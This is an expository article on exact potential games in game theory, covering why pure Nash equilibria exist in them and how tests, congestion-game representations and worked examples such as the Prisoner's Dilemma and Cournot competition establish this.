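# Exact potential games: why pure equilibria exist and why better-response dynamics reach them

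## What is an exact potential game?

In a game, each player makes a choice, and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A game is an exact potential game if a single function assigns a number to every combination of choices so that, whenever one player alone changes his choice, the number changes by exactly the amount he gains or loses. This function is called the game's potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). Robert Rosenthal had found a large family of examples in 1973, in games where people crowd onto shared resources. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, lists genetic competition, network congestion and competition between firms among the applications.

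Exact potential games interest economists and computer scientists because, when there are finitely many strategies, they always have a stable outcome in which nobody randomises, and players who improve their own payoffs one at a time always reach such an outcome. Neither property holds for games in general. Matching pennies, a game between two players with a coin each, lacks both.

### Players, profiles and equilibria

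A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile, and the player prefers higher numbers. If players want to minimize something, such as time lost in traffic, the payoff is that quantity with a minus sign. In the basic model, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

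Let s = (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be a strategy profile, where sᵢ is player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ is the strategies of all the other players. If player i switches to another strategy tᵢ while the others keep theirs, the switch is called a unilateral deviation, and the new profile is (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). The strategy tᵢ is a better response to s₋ᵢ if it gives player i a strictly higher payoff than sᵢ, and a best response if no strategy gives player i a higher payoff than tᵢ.

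A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no unilateral deviation raises the deviator's payoff. In symbols, with uᵢ for player i's payoff:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ.

In a pure equilibrium, no player leaves his choice to chance. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, interprets such an equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players, in which everyone is used to how the others play and no one has a reason to change his own choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that the equilibrium condition does not consider groups of players who might change their choices together, and does not explain how players would reach the equilibrium.

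Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar; if they differ, player 1 pays player 2 a dollar. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: Head | Player 2: Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

At (Head, Head) and (Tail, Tail), player 2 loses a dollar and would win one by turning his coin over. At (Head, Tail) and (Tail, Head), the same is true of player 1. In each of the four profiles, one player gains by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player tosses his coin fairly.

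For a number ε ≥ 0, an ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by a unilateral deviation. With ε = 0, this is the ordinary pure Nash equilibrium. The number ε is an absolute amount of payoff, not a percentage. Relaxing the condition this way can help very little. In matching pennies, the loser in each cell would gain 2 by switching, so every profile is a 2-equilibrium and no profile is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2.

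### The definition

An exact potential is a function P on strategy profiles such that, for every player i, every pair of strategies sᵢ and tᵢ, and every choice s₋ᵢ by the others,

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The left side is what player i gains by the switch, and the right side is the change in P. A game is an exact potential game if it has such a function. The players may have quite different payoff functions, but the same P must satisfy the equation for all of them.

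Monderer and Shapley illustrate the definition with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate cells and each either confesses or stays silent. With their numbers, and with the potential in the right-hand part of the table, the game is:

| | Payoffs: 2 confesses | Payoffs: 2 silent | P: 2 confesses | P: 2 silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 confesses** | 1, 1 | 9, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **1 silent** | 0, 9 | 6, 6 | 3 | 0 |

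To check that P is an exact potential, take every pair of cells that differ in one player's choice. There are four such pairs.

| Who switches from silent to confessing | Other player | Mover's payoff | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | confesses | 0 to 1, gain 1 | 3 to 4, rise 1 |
| Player 1 | silent | 6 to 9, gain 3 | 0 to 3, rise 3 |
| Player 2 | confesses | 0 to 1, gain 1 | 3 to 4, rise 1 |
| Player 2 | silent | 6 to 9, gain 3 | 0 to 3, rise 3 |

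Reversing each switch only changes the signs of the numbers, so the check is complete. The equation applies only when one player switches and the other doesn't, so it doesn't cover diagonal moves in the table. For example, when both suspects go from silence to confession at once, each loses 5 while P rises by 4, which doesn't contradict the equation.

The word "exact" matters. In much of elementary game theory a payoff function is only a ranking. Osborne warns that if three outcomes pay a player 1, 2 and 10, all one may conclude is the order in which he prefers them. An exact potential depends on the sizes of the gains as well, and a small change to one payoff can destroy it. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives a neat case. He starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 6 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator. It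 has an exact potential. He then raises player 2's payoff from joint defection to 2, which alters nobody's ranking of the four outcomes. Now start from joint cooperation. If player 1 defects first and player 2 follows, the gains are 1 and 2. If player 2 goes first, they are 1 and 1. P at joint defection would have to lie both 3 and 2 above P at joint cooperation, so there is no such P. (The altered game still has a looser, ordinal potential, which matches only the signs of the gains.)

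### Splitting a payoff into two parts

The definition has an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. A game has the exact potential P if and only if each player's payoff is

uᵢ(s) = P(s) + Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ),

where Wᵢ is some function of the other players' strategies only.

The proof takes a few lines. Move the terms of the defining equation around so that each side concerns one profile:

uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

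So the difference uᵢ − P doesn't change when only player i changes strategy. It therefore depends only on s₋ᵢ, and we call it Wᵢ. Conversely, suppose uᵢ = P + Wᵢ, where Wᵢ depends only on s₋ᵢ, and let player i deviate. Wᵢ stays the same because the other players keep their strategies, so it cancels when we subtract player i's old payoff from the new one. The change in uᵢ therefore equals the change in P, which is the defining equation.

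*Separable games* (2020) uses this derivation to conclude that every exact potential game is strategically equivalent to a game in which all players receive P itself. A player who switches strategy alone gains or loses the same amount in both games, so the two have the same pure equilibria. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises potential games by the same two parts, which it calls a coordination game (everyone gets the same payoff) and a dummy game (no player's own choice affects his payoff).

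In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, subtracting P from player 1's payoff gives W₁, which is 1 − 4 = 0 − 3 = −3 if player 2 confesses and 9 − 3 = 6 − 0 = 6 if player 2 is silent. By symmetry, W₂ takes the same values. This split shows what goes wrong in the dilemma. In the coordination part, joint confession is the best outcome for both suspects. A suspect who confesses gains 8 from the other's silence, and one who stays silent gains 6. All of this gain comes from the dummy part, which rises by 9 while P falls by 1 or 3 respectively, and a suspect cannot influence his own dummy part.

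Wᵢ need not be a constant. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) defines a potential game as one where each payoff equals the potential plus a fixed number cᵢ, and wrongly describes this as equivalent to Monderer and Shapley's definition, which is much broader. If both players' payoffs were P plus a constant, player 1's payoff minus player 2's would be the same in every cell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that difference is 0, 9, −9 and 0, so no choice of P and constants can produce it, yet the game has an exact potential. The narrower definition covers only games of common interest, in which the players' payoffs differ by fixed sums.

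The slip does not affect the paper's theorem about players who best-respond, because a best response depends only on comparisons between a player's own options with the others' choices held fixed, and Wᵢ cancels out of those comparisons. The slip does limit what we can conclude from the paper's comparisons of payoff levels. Changing the functions Wᵢ doesn't change any incentives, but it can turn an equilibrium where everyone's payoff is high into one where everyone's is low.

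### The potential is unique up to a constant

An exact potential is unique up to an additive constant. If P is an exact potential, then so is P + c for any constant c, since c cancels in every difference. Conversely, suppose P and Q are both exact potentials of the same game. When a player deviates, P and Q both change by the change in that player's payoff, so P − Q stays the same. Now take any two profiles s and t. Starting from s, let the players switch one at a time to their strategies in t. Each switch is a unilateral deviation, so P − Q has the same value at s and t. Since s and t were arbitrary, P − Q is constant.

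The level of P is therefore arbitrary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the values 0, −1, −1, −4 would work as well as 4, 3, 3, 0. Sandholm notes that one can choose the value of P freely at a single profile, and the deviators' gains then determine it everywhere else.

### Three drivers and two roads

Two-by-two tables are too small to show much movement, so this example has three drivers, each of whom takes road A or road B. On road A, each driver's payoff is minus the number of drivers on that road. Road B is narrower, and each driver's payoff there is minus twice the number of drivers on it.

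There are eight profiles, but the drivers are interchangeable, so all that matters is how many of them are on A.

| Drivers on A | Payoff of each driver on A | Payoff of each driver on B | Sum of payoffs | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none there | −6 | −18 | −12 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −7 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −6 | −5 |
| 3 | −3 | none there | −9 | −6 |

The values of P come from a formula that Rosenthal found for games of this kind. Here it is enough to check them against the definition, and three comparisons do it:

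- With everybody on B, a driver who moves to A pays 1 instead of 6. He saves 5, and P goes from −12 to −7.
- With one driver on A, a second who joins him pays 2 instead of 4. He saves 2, and P goes from −7 to −5.
- With two drivers on A, the third would pay 3 there instead of 2 on B. He loses 1, and P goes from −5 to −6.

Moves from A to B reverse these, so this covers every unilateral deviation. The pure equilibria are the three profiles with two drivers on A and one on B. The driver on B would lose 1 by switching to A, and either driver on A would lose 2 by switching to B, since sharing B would raise his cost from 2 to 4. The three profiles differ only in which driver is on B, and every driver has a cost of 2 in all of them.

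The other profiles illustrate ε-equilibrium. When all three drivers take A, each could save 1 by moving to B, so that profile is a 1-equilibrium but not an equilibrium. The largest saving available to any driver is 2 when one driver is on A and 5 when nobody is.

Each driver's payoff is P plus W, and W is not constant here either. It is 6 if both of the other drivers are on B, and 3 if at least one of them is on A. For instance, when both others are on B, a driver gets −1 on A, where P is −7, and −6 on B, where P is −12, so his payoff exceeds P by 6 on either road.

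### What the potential is not

P is different from total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs add up to 2 when both confess, 9 when one does and 12 when neither does, while P is 4, 3 and 0, so P ranks the outcomes in the opposite order. For the drivers, P and the sum happen to peak at the same place, with two on A, but they change by different amounts along the way. When the first driver leaves the crowded road B, he saves 5 and the two he leaves behind save 2 each, so the sum rises by 9. P rises by only 5, the mover's own saving.

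No one pursues P as a goal. Each driver compares his own cost on the two roads and need not know that P exists. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether a few competing firms, each seeking its own profit, behave as if someone were maximising a "fictitious" objective. She worked out conditions under which their equilibria match the solution of a single maximisation problem.

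A small case shows how odd the fictitious objective can be. Let two firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same good, and let each unit earn 12 − q₁ − q₂ above its cost. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and firm 2's is the same with the labels exchanged. The formula that Yildiz gives for markets with linear demand yields

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

This exceeds firm 1's profit by 12q₂ − q₂², which depends only on firm 2's quantity, as the split form requires. P is highest when each firm produces 4. That is an equilibrium because a firm whose rival produces 4 earns q(8 − q), which is largest at q = 4. Total output is then 8, but the firms' combined profit would be highest at a total of 6. The combined benefit to firms and buyers would be highest at 12, where an extra unit is worth no more than it costs to make.

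## How can one tell whether a game has an exact potential?

So far each potential was given, and checking it took only subtraction. The payoffs alone are enough to determine whether an exact potential exists, and when one does, the same arithmetic produces it.

### Gains around a closed path

A path is a sequence of strategy profiles, each of which differs from the one before it in exactly one player's strategy. A closed path ends at the profile where it began. At each step, the mover is the player who changes strategy, and his gain is the change in his own payoff, which is negative if he loses. The total gain along a path is the sum of the movers' gains.

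If a game has an exact potential P, the gains sum to zero around every closed path, because each gain equals the change in P and P ends at the value it started from. Conversely, Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if the gains sum to zero around every closed path of four moves (*Potential Games*, Theorem 2.8).

The relevant four-move paths involve two players. Player i switches from x to x′, player j switches from y to y′, then i goes back to x and j goes back to y, while everyone else keeps the same strategy. Here are the sums for the two games from the previous section, starting with both players silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and both showing heads in matching pennies.

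| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gain | Matching pennies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 confesses (6 to 9) | 3 | Player 2 turns to Tail (−1 to 1) | 2 |
| Player 2 confesses (0 to 1) | 1 | Player 1 turns to Tail (−1 to 1) | 2 |
| Player 1 goes silent (1 to 0) | −1 | Player 2 turns to Head (−1 to 1) | 2 |
| Player 2 goes silent (9 to 6) | −3 | Player 1 turns to Head (−1 to 1) | 2 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **Sum** | **8** |

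A two-by-two game has only one such path, apart from the choice of starting point and direction. Reversing the direction only flips the sign of the sum, so the game has an exact potential if and only if that one sum is zero. It is zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma but not for matching pennies. Yildiz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one payoff changed, has a sum of 1, so it has no exact potential either.

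Rearranging the four gains gives a version that is easier to interpret:

[uᵢ(x′, y′) − uᵢ(x, y′)] − [uᵢ(x′, y) − uᵢ(x, y)] = [uⱼ(x′, y′) − uⱼ(x′, y)] − [uⱼ(x, y′) − uⱼ(x, y)].

The left side is how much j's switch changes i's gain from switching, and the right side is how much i's switch changes j's gain from switching. In an exact potential game the two sides are equal for every pair of players. They are equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a suspect gains 3 by confessing if the other is silent and 1 if the other confesses, so each suspect's confession cuts the other's gain from confessing by 2. They differ in matching pennies, where player 2's switch to Tail raises player 1's gain from switching to Tail by 4, from −2 to 2, while player 1's switch lowers player 2's gain by 4.

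### Why four moves are enough

The proof constructs a candidate potential P from any base profile z. To get from z to a profile s, players 1 to n switch in order to their strategies in s, and P(s) is the sum of the gains each player makes from their own switch. It remains to show that P is an exact potential whenever the four-move equation holds.

Suppose player j plays tⱼ instead of sⱼ, and compare the two sums. The players before j move before he does, so their gains are the same in both. Let D(m) be player j's gain from switching from sⱼ to tⱼ when the other players numbered up to m play as in s and those after m play as in z. Player j's own step changes the sum by D(j). After him comes some player i, who moves from zᵢ to sᵢ. By the four-move equation, j's switch changes i's gain by exactly as much as i's move changes j's gain from switching, which is D(i) − D(i−1). The total change in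 P is therefore

D(j) + [D(j+1) − D(j)] + … + [D(n) − D(n−1)] = D(n).

D(n) is player j's gain from the switch when everyone else plays as in s. This is the defining equation of an exact potential, so the proof is complete. The proof does not require the number of strategies to be finite.

*Potential games, path independence and Poisson's binomial distribution* (Sen, 2018) includes a game that can be used to try the construction. Three firms sell an indivisible good that costs nothing to make. Firms 1 and 2 can each make at most one unit and firm 3 at most two, and the price is 6 minus the total number of units. Let P be 0 when nobody produces. If firm 1 makes a unit, it earns 5. If firm 3 then makes two, it sells them at 3 each and earns 6, so P(1, 0, 2) = 11. In the other order, firm 3 earns 8 from its two units and firm 1 then earns 3, which also adds up to 11. If firm 2 then makes a unit,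 it earns 2, so P(1, 1, 2) = 13.

Sen's theorem is that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if, for each profile, every way of reaching it from the base profile with each player switching at most once gives the same sum of the switching players' gains. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, states the four-move condition in much the same form. When two players each switch once, the sum of their gains must be the same whoever goes first. This rewords the condition more than it adds a new test, but it makes clear where the condition comes from. Luckraz calls it the discrete analogue of the calculus fact that one may differentiate in two variables in either order.

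### How many sums must one check?

Two players with ten strategies each have 45 pairs of strategies apiece, so there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 four-move paths. Hino (2011) showed that it is enough to check 81 of them. If each player's strategies are numbered and the profiles are laid out as a grid, every four-move path runs around the edge of a rectangle. The gains around a rectangle equal the sum of the gains around the unit squares inside it, because each inner edge belongs to two squares whose paths run along it in opposite directions, so its gains cancel. If the gains around every unit square sum to zero, so do the gains around every rectangle. Only the 9 × 9 = 81 paths on which both players move between neighbouring strategies therefore need checking.

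With three or more players, even this list contains repeats. Sen's method starts from the base profile and takes the profiles where two players have left their base strategies, then those where three have, and so on. For each profile, it compares the sums obtained when different players move last. The counts are as follows.

| Game | All four-move paths | Neighbouring strategies only | Sen's method |
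|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ten strategies each | 2,025 | 81 | 81 |
| Three players, ten strategies each | 60,750 | 2,430 | 1,701 |
| Ten players, two strategies each | 11,520 | 11,520 | 4,097 |
| Sen's three firms | 15 | 11 | 9 |

Checking the shorter list takes more memory. Sandholm, who gets the same totals by building a candidate potential and checking the remaining equations, points out that this method requires storing a value for every profile. A computer that checks unit squares can discard each one before moving to the next.

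Sandholm also gives a test for two-player games that doesn't use paths. It takes each player's payoff matrix, subtracts from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole matrix. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting matrices are the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's payoffs 1, 9, 0, 6 become −½, ½, ½, −½, and so do player 2's, so the game has an exact potential. In matching pennies all the averages are zero, so the matrices don't change. One is the negative of the other, so the game has no exact potential. With more players, the test is repeated for each pair of players and each combination of the others' choices.

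### Smooth payoffs

Often a strategy is a quantity, a price or an effort level, and there are infinitely many squares to check. Suppose each player chooses a number from an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Let player i move by a small amount h and player j by a small amount k, divide both sides of the four-move equation by hk, and let h and k shrink to zero. The result is

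∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ for every two players i and j, at every profile.

This cross-derivative condition is necessary for an exact potential, and Monderer and Shapley show that it is also sufficient. Integrating both sides over the rectangle from x to x′ and from y to y′ gives the four-move equation, and the earlier proof then applies. Hino describes the finite test on neighbouring strategies as a faithful translation of a criterion for continuous games.

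Adding up gains along a path becomes an integral. Choose a base profile z and a smooth path x(t) that runs from z at t = 0 to s at t = 1. Then

P(s) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂uᵢ/∂sᵢ)(x(t)) · xᵢ′(t) dt.

Each term adds up player i's marginal gain over his own movement along the path. When the cross-derivative condition holds, the total is the same for every path from z to s, so one can pick the path that is easiest to integrate along.

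In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the total quantity Q determines the price. Sen's three firms are a case of it with whole units. Let the price be a − bQ and let firm i's cost be cᵢ(qᵢ), so that its profit is qᵢ(a − bQ) − cᵢ(qᵢ). Differentiating with respect to qᵢ gives

a − 2bqᵢ − b Σ_{j≠i} qⱼ − cᵢ′(qᵢ).

Differentiating again with respect to another firm's quantity gives −b. This is the same for every pair of firms, so the game has an exact potential, whatever the cost functions are. (*Potential Games* prints this cross derivative as a. That is a slip, since a is a constant and drops out at the second differentiation.)

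For the integral, start with every firm at zero and let the firms raise their output one after another. Firm i's step contributes aqᵢ − bqᵢ² − bqᵢ(q₁ + … + qᵢ₋₁) − cᵢ(qᵢ), apart from a constant, and the sum is

P(q) = a Σᵢ qᵢ − b Σᵢ qᵢ² − b Σ_{i<j} qᵢqⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ(qᵢ).

With a = 6, b = 1 and no costs, this formula gives the 11 and the 13 from Sen's game. The four-move test also shows, without calculus, that an exact potential exists. If firm j sells k more units, the price drops by bk, so firm i gains bhk less from selling h more units. Likewise, if firm i sells h more units, firm j gains bhk less from selling k more.

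Linear demand is essential here. If the price is some other smooth function F(Q), firm i's cross derivative is F′(Q) + qᵢF″(Q) and firm j's is F′(Q) + qⱼF″(Q). Where demand is curved, these differ whenever the two firms produce different amounts. The firms must also affect each other's prices equally. If each unit sold by firm 2 lowers firm 1's price by 1, but each unit sold by firm 1 lowers firm 2's price by 2, the cross derivatives are −1 and −2, so there is no exact potential.

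When payoffs are discontinuous, the derivative test doesn't apply, but the four-move test still does. Suppose two shops with no costs compete for a single customer, who buys from the cheaper shop or, if prices are equal, from either with equal probability. Shop 1 starts at a price of 1 and shop 2 at a price of 2. Shop 1 raises its price to 2, shop 2 raises its price to 3, shop 1 returns to 1, and shop 2 returns to 2. The mover's expected gains are 0, −1, −1 and 0. They sum to −2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

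### Congestion games

For one large family of games nobody needs to run a test. In Rosenthal's congestion games, there is a set of resources, such as roads, and each strategy is a set of resources, such as a route made of several roads. A resource r pays each of its users an amount vᵣ(k) that depends only on the number k of users. It may be negative, and it need not fall as the number grows. A player's payoff is the sum over the resources he uses. Writing nᵣ(s) for the number of players who use r at profile s, Rosenthal's potential is

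P(s) = Σᵣ [vᵣ(1) + vᵣ(2) + … + vᵣ(nᵣ(s))].

To see why P is an exact potential, suppose one player switches strategies. Resources he uses both before and after the switch keep the same number of users, so they contribute the same amount to P and to his payoff. On each resource he leaves, the bracket loses its last term, which is what he was getting from that resource. On each resource he joins, the bracket gains a term, vᵣ evaluated at the old number of users plus one, which is what he now gets from it. So P changes by what he gains on the resources he joins minus what he gives up on those he leaves, which is the change in his payoff.

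One can picture the users of a road arriving one at a time, each paying the cost at the moment he arrives and none of the later increases. P is the total of these arrival costs, with a minus sign. For the three drivers, where road A costs as much as the number of cars on it and road B costs twice that, it gives these values:

| Drivers on A | Terms for A | Terms for B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2 − 4 − 6 | −12 |
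| 1 | −1 | −2 − 4 | −7 |
| 2 | −1 − 2 | −2 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 − 2 − 3 | none | −6 |

These are the numbers from the previous section. P differs from the sum of payoffs because it leaves out the later increases.

The proof depends on a resource giving all its users the same payoff. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which each player picks one resource and crowding may affect players to different degrees. He proved that these games still have pure equilibria as long as additional users of a resource never make anyone better off, but in general they have no exact potential. For example, suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and sharing a road lowers driver 1's payoff by 1 and driver 2's by 3. Start with both on road A. Driver 2 moves to B and gains 3, driver 1 follows and loses 1, driver 2 returns to A and gains 3,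 and driver 1 returns to A and loses 1. These changes sum to 4, but they would sum to zero if the game had an exact potential.

### Every finite exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result: every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. One can replace each strategy with a set of resources without changing any player's payoff at any profile. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof, which takes the split uᵢ = P + Wᵢ and constructs resources that produce each part.

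The common part can be built from one resource for each strategy profile t. A player uses the resource for t whenever t lists the strategy he is playing. When the players are at s, all n of them use the resource for s, and every other resource has fewer than n users. The resource for t gives each user P(t) if all n players use it, and zero otherwise. Each player therefore receives P(s) in total from these resources.

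For Wᵢ, we create one resource for each player i and each combination t₋ᵢ of the others' strategies. Player i always uses it. Any other player uses it unless he is playing the strategy that t₋ᵢ lists for him. Player i is therefore alone on it exactly when the others play t₋ᵢ. The resource gives a payoff of Wᵢ(t₋ᵢ) to a lone user and zero to each user when there are two or more.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this takes four resources for the profiles and four for the W parts. Suppose player 1 confesses and player 2 is silent. Both use the resource for that profile, which gives each of them P = 3. Player 1 is the only user of the resource that gives W₁ when player 2 is silent, and gets 6. Player 2 is the only user of the resource that gives W₂ when player 1 confesses, and gets −3. The other resources have the wrong number of users and give nothing. The totals are 9 and 0, as in the original table.

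These resources are bookkeeping devices, and the construction uses many of them. Rosenthal's description of the three-driver game uses two roads, while this one uses 8 + 12 = 20 resources. Two players with N strategies each need N² + 2N resources, the same count as in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020). If each player has two strategies, the number grows exponentially with the number of players. For 20 such players, that paper's version uses 2²⁰ + 2¹¹ resources, or about a million, and it covers only a special class of games. The paper has to restrict the class because the general construction sets the resources' payoffs from P. In the paper's setting, each party knows only part of the payoffs and can't work out P alone.

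So a game can be a congestion game in this sense without anything in it getting crowded. Milchtaich (2013), in *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, strengthened the converse by showing that every finite exact potential game is isomorphic to one in which players choose routes through a network from a common origin to a common destination, and no road's cost falls as more players use it. Some roads are open to only one player, and costs may be negative. He also showed that every finite game, including matching pennies, has such a representation if players may count for different amounts of traffic or have different costs on the same road. With equal weights and common costs, only exact potential games do.

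### How special these games are

Exact potential games are scarce, and one can say how scarce by counting the numbers needed to describe a game. Take n players with k strategies each. There are kⁿ profiles and n payoffs at each, so a game is a list of n·kⁿ numbers. An exact potential game needs kⁿ numbers for P and kⁿ⁻¹ for each of the n functions Wᵢ. One of these is redundant, since adding a constant to P and subtracting it from every Wᵢ leaves all the payoffs alone. So the exact potential games form a space of dimension

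kⁿ + n·kⁿ⁻¹ − 1,

a count that Sandholm credits to Monderer and Shapley.

| Game | Dimension of all games | Dimension of exact potential games |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, two strategies each | 8 | 7 |
| Three players, two strategies each | 24 | 19 |
| Two players, ten strategies each | 200 | 119 |
| Ten players, two strategies each | 10,240 | 6,143 |

The difference between the last two columns is the number of independent linear equations a game must satisfy to have an exact potential. Sen's method uses the same number of equations for these games, so no test made up of linear equations could use fewer.

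For three players with two strategies each, the gap is 5, although there are six four-move paths to check. The eight profiles correspond to the corners of a cube, each edge is a switch by one player, and the four-move paths are the six faces. Going around every face clockwise, as seen from outside, crosses each edge once in each direction, so the six sums of the movers' payoff changes add up to zero in every game. If five of the sums are zero, the sixth must be zero too.

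Among games with n players and k strategies each, the exact potential games form a subspace with a fraction 1/n + 1/k − 1/(n·kⁿ) of the dimensions. This is 7/8 for two-by-two games and about a fifth for ten players with ten strategies each. Because the subspace has fewer dimensions than the full space, it has no volume, just as a plane has none in a room. A game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has an exact potential with probability zero. When an applied model has one, the reason is nearly always structural, such as a price that falls linearly with total output or a road that delays every driver equally. Payoffs estimated from data will almost never pass the test exactly, but games that nearly pass keep some of the properties, with ε-equilibria in place of exact ones.

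## Why is a maximiser of the potential a pure Nash equilibrium?

In a game with an exact potential P, every strategy profile that maximises P is a pure Nash equilibrium.

1. P has a maximiser, a profile s\* with P(s\*) ≥ P(s) for every profile s.
2. If player i alone switches to a strategy tᵢ, the result is another profile, so P(tᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≤ P(s\*).
3. Player i's gain from the switch equals the change in P, so his gain is zero or negative.

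This holds for every player and every switch, so nobody can gain by deviating alone from s\*. For the three drivers, P is highest when two of them take road A, and for the two suspects, it is highest when both confess.

Step 1 can fail when players have infinitely many strategies, so infinite games need extra conditions. Step 2 compares s\* only with profiles in which one player has switched strategy, so a profile can be an equilibrium without maximising P. Step 3 still works if P doesn't match the players' gains exactly, as long as P rises whenever a player gains by switching.

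### When does P have a maximiser?

In a finite game, P takes finitely many values, so it has a maximum. Every finite exact potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium.

Monderer and Shapley gave two results for infinite games. The first is for games with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets (for sets of numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like [0, 1]). P is then continuous, because P(s) is a sum of payoff differences along a path from a base profile. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its highest value, so P has a maximiser, which is a pure equilibrium.

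The second result assumes only that the payoffs are bounded. If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, no player can gain more than 2M by switching strategy, so with n players P stays within 2Mn of its value at the base profile. P may still have no highest value, but it has a least upper bound, and at some profile P is less than ε below that bound. No player can raise P, and therefore their own payoff, by ε or more by switching from that profile, so it is an ε-equilibrium.

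One-player games show why the conditions matter. Suppose the player chooses x from the open interval (0, 1) and receives x. Then P = x, and he can always gain by moving closer to 1, so there is no equilibrium. But there is an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0; for example, 0.99 is a 0.01-equilibrium. If he may choose any real number, he can gain any amount by choosing a larger one, so there is no ε-equilibrium for any ε > 0. On the closed interval [0, 1], the equilibrium is x = 1. Continuity matters here too, because if the payoff is x below 1 but 0 at 1, there is again no equilibrium.

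Norde and Tijs (1996) pointed out in *Determinateness of Strategic Games with a Potential* that an upper bound on P is enough for ε-equilibria to exist. For example, if a single player chooses a positive number x and receives −1/x, the payoffs have no lower bound, but every x above 1/ε is an ε-equilibrium.

An upper bound on the payoffs is not enough. In a game from the same paper, players 1 and 2 choose positive whole numbers i and j.

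| | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = i | 0 | −1 | 2i − 1 |
| j = i + 1 | −1 | 0 | 2i |
| any other j | 1 − 2j | −2i | 0 |

No payoff is positive. Player 1 wants to match player 2's number, and player 2 wants to name a number exactly one higher than player 1's. They can't both succeed, and whoever fails could gain at least 1 by switching, so there is no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. If the players take turns correcting their choices, the numbers increase forever and P rises by 1 each time.

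### Infinitely many strategies or players

The player who receives x on the whole line can always gain by switching, but he can also make his payoff as large as he likes. Norde and Tijs therefore used a weaker notion, the (ε, k)-equilibrium, in which each player either can gain at most ε by switching or already receives at least k, where ε is small and k is large. They proved that an exact potential game has an (ε, k)-equilibrium for every ε > 0 and every k if all players but one have finitely many strategies.

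If P has an upper bound, this follows from the argument above. If it has none, let player n be the one with infinitely many strategies. Player n's payoff is P + Wₙ, where Wₙ depends only on the others' strategies. Those strategies have finitely many combinations, so Wₙ has a lowest value l. Since P has no upper bound, some profile has P at least k − l. If we keep player n's strategy from that profile and move the others to the combination that makes P highest given that strategy, none of the others can gain by changing strategy alone. P is still at least k − l, so player n receives at least (k − l) + l = k.

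Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, extended this to generalised ordinal potentials, which need only rise whenever a mover gains. He also showed that an exact equilibrium exists if player n's strategy set is compact and his payoff is upper semicontinuous in his own strategy, meaning that the payoff at a point is never lower than the limit of payoffs at nearby points. For an exact potential, the proof starts from the fact that player n has a best response to each combination of the others' strategies. With the others' strategies fixed, P and his payoff differ by a constant, so his best response also maximises P. There are finitely many such combinations, so one of these maxima is the largest, and P has a maximiser.

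The result can fail when two players have infinite strategy sets. Suppose two players name positive whole numbers i and j and receive i − j and j − i. The potential is i + j. The payoffs sum to zero, so at least one player receives 0 or less, and he can gain as much as he likes by naming a higher number. There is therefore no (ε, k)-equilibrium for any positive k. Norde and Tijs compare this with a game where both players receive i + j. It has the same potential, but if player 1 names k and player 2 names 1, both receive more than k. Whether a profile is an (ε, k)-equilibrium therefore depends on the functions Wᵢ as well as on P, because it depends on how much the players receive.

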